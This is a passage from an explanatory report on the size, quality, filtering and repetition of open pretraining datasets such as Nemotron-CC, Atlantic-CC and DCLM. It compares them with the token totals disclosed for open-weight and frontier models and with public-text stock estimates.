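Their own pipeline extracts and cleans the text, removes exact and near duplicates, scores the pages for quality, and generates new text from them. It differs from DCLM's in three ways. It scores each page with several classifiers instead of one, so a useful page that one classifier underrates can still be kept. It relies less on rule-based filters. It also uses a language model to rephrase web text, which adds tokens without adding pages.

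Su and colleagues deduplicated the 4.4 trillion original tokens in their dataset across the whole collection. They report that it has four times as many unique real tokens as DCLM-Baseline, which implies that DCLM-Baseline has only about 1.1 trillion. Fang and colleagues also found many copies in DCLM-Baseline, which remained because its builders divided the text into parts and deduplicated each part separately.

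Nemotron-CC's published size is less than half of FineWeb's, but it may contain more distinct English web pages. It has 4.4 trillion original tokens, while FineWeb has an estimated 3 trillion tokens of distinct text. The comparison is approximate because the two teams used different extraction and matching methods.

Su and colleagues tested the dataset by training 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, models trained on the full dataset matched those trained on the smaller DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on a high-quality subset scored 5.6 points higher.

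They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on a similar number. The new model scored 5 points higher on MMLU, 3.1 points higher on ARC-Challenge (a test of school science questions) and 0.5 points higher on average across ten tests. If MMLU and ARC-Challenge are among the ten, the new model must have scored about 0.4 points lower on average on the other eight.

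Nemotron-CC supplied 7.2 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. The dataset has only 6.3 trillion tokens, so some of its text must have been repeated. The run shows that a model trained this long on a mix that includes Nemotron-CC can compete with Llama 3.1 8B. It doesn't show how much of that result came from the dataset, because more than half of the training text came from other sources. The effect of the synthetic text is even harder to isolate, because the pipeline also changed the classifiers and rules.

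### Atlantic-CC

Rules and small classifiers are crude, but builders rely on them because running a large language model over billions of pages costs too much. For Atlantic-CC, Liang first built a system that uses a large language model despite the cost. The model receives the raw code of a web page and a written description of useful training text, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. This replaces both text extraction and filtering.

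From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the resulting datasets and measured their prediction error in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a test text. Models trained on the new method's data had up to 12.9% lower error than those trained on data from the other two pipelines. The largest dataset in this comparison was also the best, so at least some of the text that DCLM's filters remove is useful.

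Liang then trained a chain of three small models, the largest with 68 million parameters, to imitate the language model's decisions to keep or discard a page. The chain matched 94.6% of those decisions. Training the 1-billion- and 2.9-billion-parameter models on text the chain kept reduced their lowest error by a further 5.3 to 9.1%. Liang used the chain, which needs less compute than the language model, to produce Atlantic-CC.

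The 13.5-fold and 1.3-fold yields come from the large language model, so they do not directly describe Atlantic-CC. They also imply that Nemotron-CC's pipeline keeps about ten times as much text as DCLM's, whereas Su and colleagues report only four times as many unique real tokens. The two comparisons probably treat copies or synthetic text differently. Better prediction by a small model, with 2.9 billion parameters, is good evidence about the quality of the text, but it does not establish how well a much larger model would perform if trained on the dataset for trillions of tokens.

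### How much better data has helped small models

Datasets have improved since 2019 through both size and selection. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effect of better data with that of better model design. They took a public dataset and a published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset.

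At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, newer data improved training as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing would have, and newer model recipes improved it as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were largely independent, and a simple sum of them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

This is a result about the quality of data and not the size of datasets, as a short calculation shows. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens needs about 6*ND* operations. A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is to use 20 tokens per parameter:

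- With *D* = 20*N*, the number of operations is 120*N*².
- Setting 120*N*² equal to 10¹⁹ gives *N* ≈ 290 million parameters.
- The model then needs *D* ≈ 5.8 billion tokens.

Even OpenWebText is larger than that. A model trained by this rule would see only a small part of any recent dataset, so trillions more tokens would make no direct difference. A larger pool could still have helped indirectly by letting builders be more selective.

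The choice of tests may also favour newer data. Some recent classifiers select text that improves test scores, so part of the twelvefold gain could reflect a closer match between the text and the tests. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between selection that lets a model reach the same performance with less data and selection that raises the best performance it can reach. They argue that only the first is possible when the original training text already matches the target. Patel and Han measured savings in computing, so their results don't show whether better data also raises the best performance a model can reach.

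Patel and Han warn that the gains may be smaller in larger models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model could use for better text, but a large model has capacity to spare and may learn something even from poor text. Strict filtering would also mean training a large model on the same data dozens of times. Citing Mohri and colleagues, they say this works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

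### Is it better to filter strictly or avoid repetition?

Mohri and colleagues found that training on unfiltered text can give better results than training on filtered text, but only under particular conditions. They compared a 670-million-token sample of DCLM-Pool with five filtered versions of it, varying model size and training length. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but eventually gave the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did better on unfiltered text than on the looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens.

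"Eventually" here means after extreme repetition. DCLM's full pipeline leaves about 14 million tokens of the sample. Training on 100 billion tokens would repeat that text about 7,000 times and the unfiltered sample about 150 times. Patel and Han's warning concerns dozens of passes, far fewer than in either case, so the experiment supports it in principle but does not show that it applies to realistic training runs.

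Mohri and colleagues repeated a simpler comparison, between unfiltered text and text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimated that unfiltered text might become the better choice at about 10³⁰ operations. That is more than a million times the computing used for the 15-trillion-token run with Nemotron-CC, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations by the formula above. Such a large extrapolation is also very uncertain.

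In their most surprising experiment, they took extra web documents, shuffled the words in each one, and mixed them into the training sample. Small models got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, did better with most of the shuffled mixtures than without them. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model can apparently use that information. This is evidence that large models tolerate noise, though the team points out that reliable-looking text that contains false statements could still do harm.

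Strict filtering does well at more ordinary levels of repetition. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the RefinedWeb-style text it was filtered from, which is ten times as large. Both runs processed the same total number of tokens, and the ten passes gave better results at several computing budgets.

The result depended on adjusting weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. In models with 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 0.550, so fresh text of the same quality is still better than repeated text. Fang and colleagues expect that if data became much scarcer than computing, a few passes over the looser dataset would beat very many over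 the strict one. Mohri and colleagues' findings a year later agree with this.

Other work agrees that moderate repetition is acceptable and that how data is repeated matters. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models kept benefiting from a small, strictly filtered dataset well beyond four passes, and continued to outperform models trained on new but less strictly filtered text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, found that repeating data within a training set did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) recommends spreading repeats out and repeating more predictable sources less.

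Some developers already repeat high-quality data in training. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models that were each trained for four passes over about 570 billion unique tokens from a high-quality part of Nemotron-CC-v2. This stage of training used 2.28 trillion tokens per model, counting repeats.

How much size matters therefore depends on how many tokens a developer plans to train on. Based on the estimates of unique text above, training on 15 trillion tokens from a single dataset would take about 14 passes over DCLM-Baseline, about five over FineWeb, or between three and four over the original part of Nemotron-CC. For a run of 1 trillion tokens, each dataset has enough unique text for a single pass, so quality matters more than size.

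Developers can also keep most of the text but use some of it more often than the rest. Marin sorts its deduplicated collection into 200 groups by topic and quality. Held reports that the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and used the results to estimate how often to use each group when training a large model. Good documents can then appear many times, while weaker ones stay in the collection but take up little of the training run. The method still relies on small models to predict what will help a large one, and Patel and Han's caveat gives reason to doubt such predictions.

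## How do open datasets compare with the data behind frontier models?

Developers of recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mostly report training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. Marin's inventory of open datasets is of similar size, at about 23 trillion tokens after deduplication. This comparison leaves out many frontier models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish training totals for their leading models.

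### What developers have disclosed

In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from a dataset of 499 billion and published the size of each source. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl portion. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no such details, citing competition and safety.

Most of the recent totals for training tokens come from developers of open-weight models. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports further training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed images and text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two models. *Motif 3* (2026), on a Korean company's model, reports 12.5 trillion.

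| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 300 billion |
| Llama 3 | Meta | Apr. 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec. 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | Apr. 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | Apr. 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Early 2026 | about 30.5 trillion, including K2's |
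| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Feb. 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | Motif | Aug. 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

Held gives the same range of 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open-weight models. Motif 3 falls below it only because its tokenizer packs more text into each token. The Motif team estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with other tokenizers.

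Developers rarely release the data behind these totals or a breakdown of it. *DeepSeek-V4* names mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but doesn't give their shares. The corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens, so the larger model made about one pass over it on average, though DeepSeek may have repeated some sources and used only part of others. The American company Arcee AI disclosed more about Trinity Large, which it trained on 17 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic.

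Meta said the data mixture for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens, including images and video. The model card lists about 40 trillion training tokens for the Scout version and 22 trillion for Maverick. Meta probably trained Scout on some of the data more than once and may have trained Maverick on only part of it.

Some developers release large models without their training data. Kimi (2026) introduced Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the release included the weights and code but not the training data, only a description of how Moonshot AI collected it.

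### Models built on open data

Fully open projects publish the training text along with the model. AI2's largest Olmo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens drawn from the 9.3-trillion-token Dolma 3 collection.

Prelude 9B is a newer example from the EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) dates the release to 3 December 2026. The model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages. About 80% of the mixture is English, mathematics and code. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* lists DCLM, Nemotron-CC, FinePDFs and HPLT 3.0 among the sources.

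OpenEuroLLM has released the part of this text used in the main training phase but is still preparing the data for the final phase. In a description of the model written during training, OpenEuroLLM planned to spend the last 20% of training, about 2 trillion tokens, on that phase. Developers often save their best text for the end of training, so the missing data may matter more than its size suggests.

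Motif 3 also relies mainly on open data. NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets supplied about 70% of its training corpus, or nearly 9 trillion tokens. Motif 3, Olmo 3 and Prelude show that open datasets can support training runs of 6 to 12.5 trillion tokens.

### Closed models and disclosure rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their training data only in general terms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists similar sources, plus data that Anthropic generated itself. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, also lists images, audio and video. None of these documents gives a token total, and all three companies have since released newer models.

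The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including its approximate size but not an exact number. The European Commission's July 2025 template has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Motif 3 and Qwen3 would both fall into the top band, although Qwen3's training total is almost three times Motif 3's. KIberblick reports that Prelude's model card includes an EU summary, but OpenEuroLLM's documents contain much more information about the data.

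California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose the number of data points in their training datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted, purchased or licensed material, and whether the developers used synthetic data. Developers can give the number as a general range, and the law doesn't specify tokens as the unit, so they could count documents instead. A company can therefore comply with the law without revealing its token total or how often it repeated the data.

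### Estimating tokens from computing

With the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, outsiders can sometimes estimate a training total from the amount of computing:

training tokens ≈ operations / (6 × active parameters)

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. Many recent models contain a large number of "experts", parts that specialise during training, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but uses only 49 billion for each token.

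Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists computing and dataset size for language models from 2010 to August 2025. Its largest dataset entry belongs to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The calculation for this model is:

- Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations.
- The model has about 5.1 billion active parameters, and six times that is 3.06 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.
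- Dividing the two gives about 160 trillion tokens, close to the 150 trillion that Epoch AI lists.

The formula also reproduces the published token totals for other models in the list. For Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, it gives 15.6 trillion tokens. This agreement is weak evidence, because Epoch AI probably calculated the operation count from the published token total. For gpt-oss-120b, the token total seems to have been calculated from the operation count instead.

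OpenAI's model card describes the dataset only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It also lists 2.1 million hours of training on H100 processors for gpt-oss-120b. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision, so the whole run could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's figure would require two thirds of that maximum, which is unusually high. Using 8-bit precision doubles the maximum, so the same figure would require one third of it, which is more typical.

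DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million processor hours, using processors similar in speed to OpenAI's. If OpenAI got the same amount of useful work from each hour, gpt-oss-120b could have processed about 85 trillion tokens, roughly half of the first estimate.

Reinforcement learning could reduce the estimate further. In this later stage of training, a model generates answers and receives rewards for good ones, which uses computing time but adds no pretraining text. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b but didn't say how many of the 2.1 million hours it took. If it took half, the estimate of 85 trillion would fall to about 42 trillion, near the top of the published range for other models.

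The figure for the smaller model in the same release is another reason for doubt. Epoch AI lists 23 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-20b, less than a sixth of its figure for gpt-oss-120b, yet OpenAI describes a single dataset for both. OpenAI could have trained the larger model on far more tokens, but differences in reinforcement learning or processor efficiency could also account for much of the gap.

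Small errors in the compute estimate change the token estimate most for models with few active parameters. An extra 10²⁴ operations would add about 33 trillion tokens to the estimate for gpt-oss-120b. The same addition would add only 1.6 trillion for Kimi K3, which has 104.2 billion active parameters according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

A similar estimate is possible for Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and about two months of training on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If Mistral used 20% of that capacity, the model could have processed about 35 trillion tokens, or about 70 trillion at 40%. Some of these tokens would represent images.

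Even a perfect estimate of the number of training tokens would not give the size of the dataset, because 160 trillion tokens could come from 16 passes over a dataset of 10 trillion.

### Growth in training data and in open datasets

Epoch AI estimates that language model datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Open English datasets grew by a similar factor, 3.2 a year, from the Pile to FineWeb, and by only 5 to 20% a year after that. But Epoch AI's data goes back to 2010, when researchers trained language models on a few million words, while the open datasets start in 2020.

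Published training totals since 2020 have grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. They rose 120-fold in the 59 months from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or 2.6 times a year. *Will we run out of data?*, an earlier Epoch AI paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, with figures updated to 2024), also reports slower growth than that trend, at 2.4 times a year across about 80 large language models.

Epoch AI's list may also mix units. The text refers to words, while the table refers to "datapoints". GPT-3's entry, 370 billion, matches the word count of its 499-billion-token dataset at 0.75 words per token, while the entries for Llama 3 and Qwen3 match published token counts. If all the early entries are in words and all the late ones in tokens, total growth is overstated by about a third. Over 15 years, that would add only about 2% a year, so mixed units don't explain the difference between 3.7 and 2.4.

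Growth in the published training totals has slowed too. About two years after Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 2.2 times as many tokens, which is growth of 1.4 to 1.5 times a year. It used slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3. The totals have still grown faster than open datasets since April 2024. Developers can raise a training total by repeating text or adding images, so totals can keep growing after the supply of new web text slows.

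### DCLM-Pool and the stock of public text

DCLM-Pool has 240 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Qwen3's training total. In a 2024 summary of their research, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Comparing the two numbers directly would suggest that DCLM-Pool already contains four fifths of that text.

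The estimate measures something else, as its steps show:

1. The team took the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as an estimate of the number of pages on the searchable web. At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the central estimate to 510 trillion.
2. They judged that 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training. Taking 20% as a middle value leaves about 100 trillion tokens.
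3. They counted the remaining text several times, because a model can learn from repeated passes. They assumed that repetition makes a dataset worth three to five times its size. A factor of about four gives 400 trillion tokens, the figure in the paper and close to the 300 trillion in the summary.

Leaving out poor text reduces the stock relative to the raw web, and counting good text about four times increases it. DCLM-Pool includes poor text and counts each page as often as it appears in the pool.

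The paper's separate estimate for Common Crawl is a better basis for comparison. It puts the archive at 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion. That is about a quarter of the estimate for the searchable web, although both contain roughly 250 billion pages. The Common Crawl figure probably excludes repeated captures of the same page. After the same adjustments for quality and repetition, Common Crawl has about 26 trillion tokens of usable text, equivalent to about 100 trillion if repeated in training. By this measure, the archive behind most open datasets contains about a quarter of the usable public text.

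How much text is usable depends on the filter, however. DCLM's pipeline keeps less than 2% of its pool, while Villalobos and colleagues count at least 10% of deduplicated text as usable. They had few experiments to guide that choice, mainly two studies of how much web text developers can remove before models get worse.

### Is open data enough?

Open datasets are as large as the training sets that developers disclose. FineWeb was released in April 2024 with 15 trillion tokens, the same number used to train Llama 3, which came out that month, although FineWeb contains many repeated pages. Fewer than two passes over Marin's 23 trillion tokens would match Qwen3's total, and earlier research found that repeated text stays nearly as useful as new text for about four passes. A developer with enough computing power could therefore train for this long on open data alone.

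Open datasets and the data behind frontier models can differ in content even when their token counts are similar. Kimi K2.5's second round of training mixed images with text, and DeepSeek added records of models carrying out tasks. Closed developers also use licensed and user data that open projects cannot distribute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, holds 3,100 trillion tokens of text, six times the searchable part. They estimate that images add the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video 1,350 trillion. Most of this material is absent from the open text datasets, but companies that run large platforms may have access to some of it.

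How much this other material improves a model is harder to establish, because frontier models also differ from fully open ones in size, computing and later training, all of which could contribute to their better results. OpenEuroLLM compares Prelude mainly with other open models, and finds it "broadly competitive" in English with fully open models of similar size. A direct test would train the same model separately on an open collection and on a closed developer's data, which only the closed developers could do.
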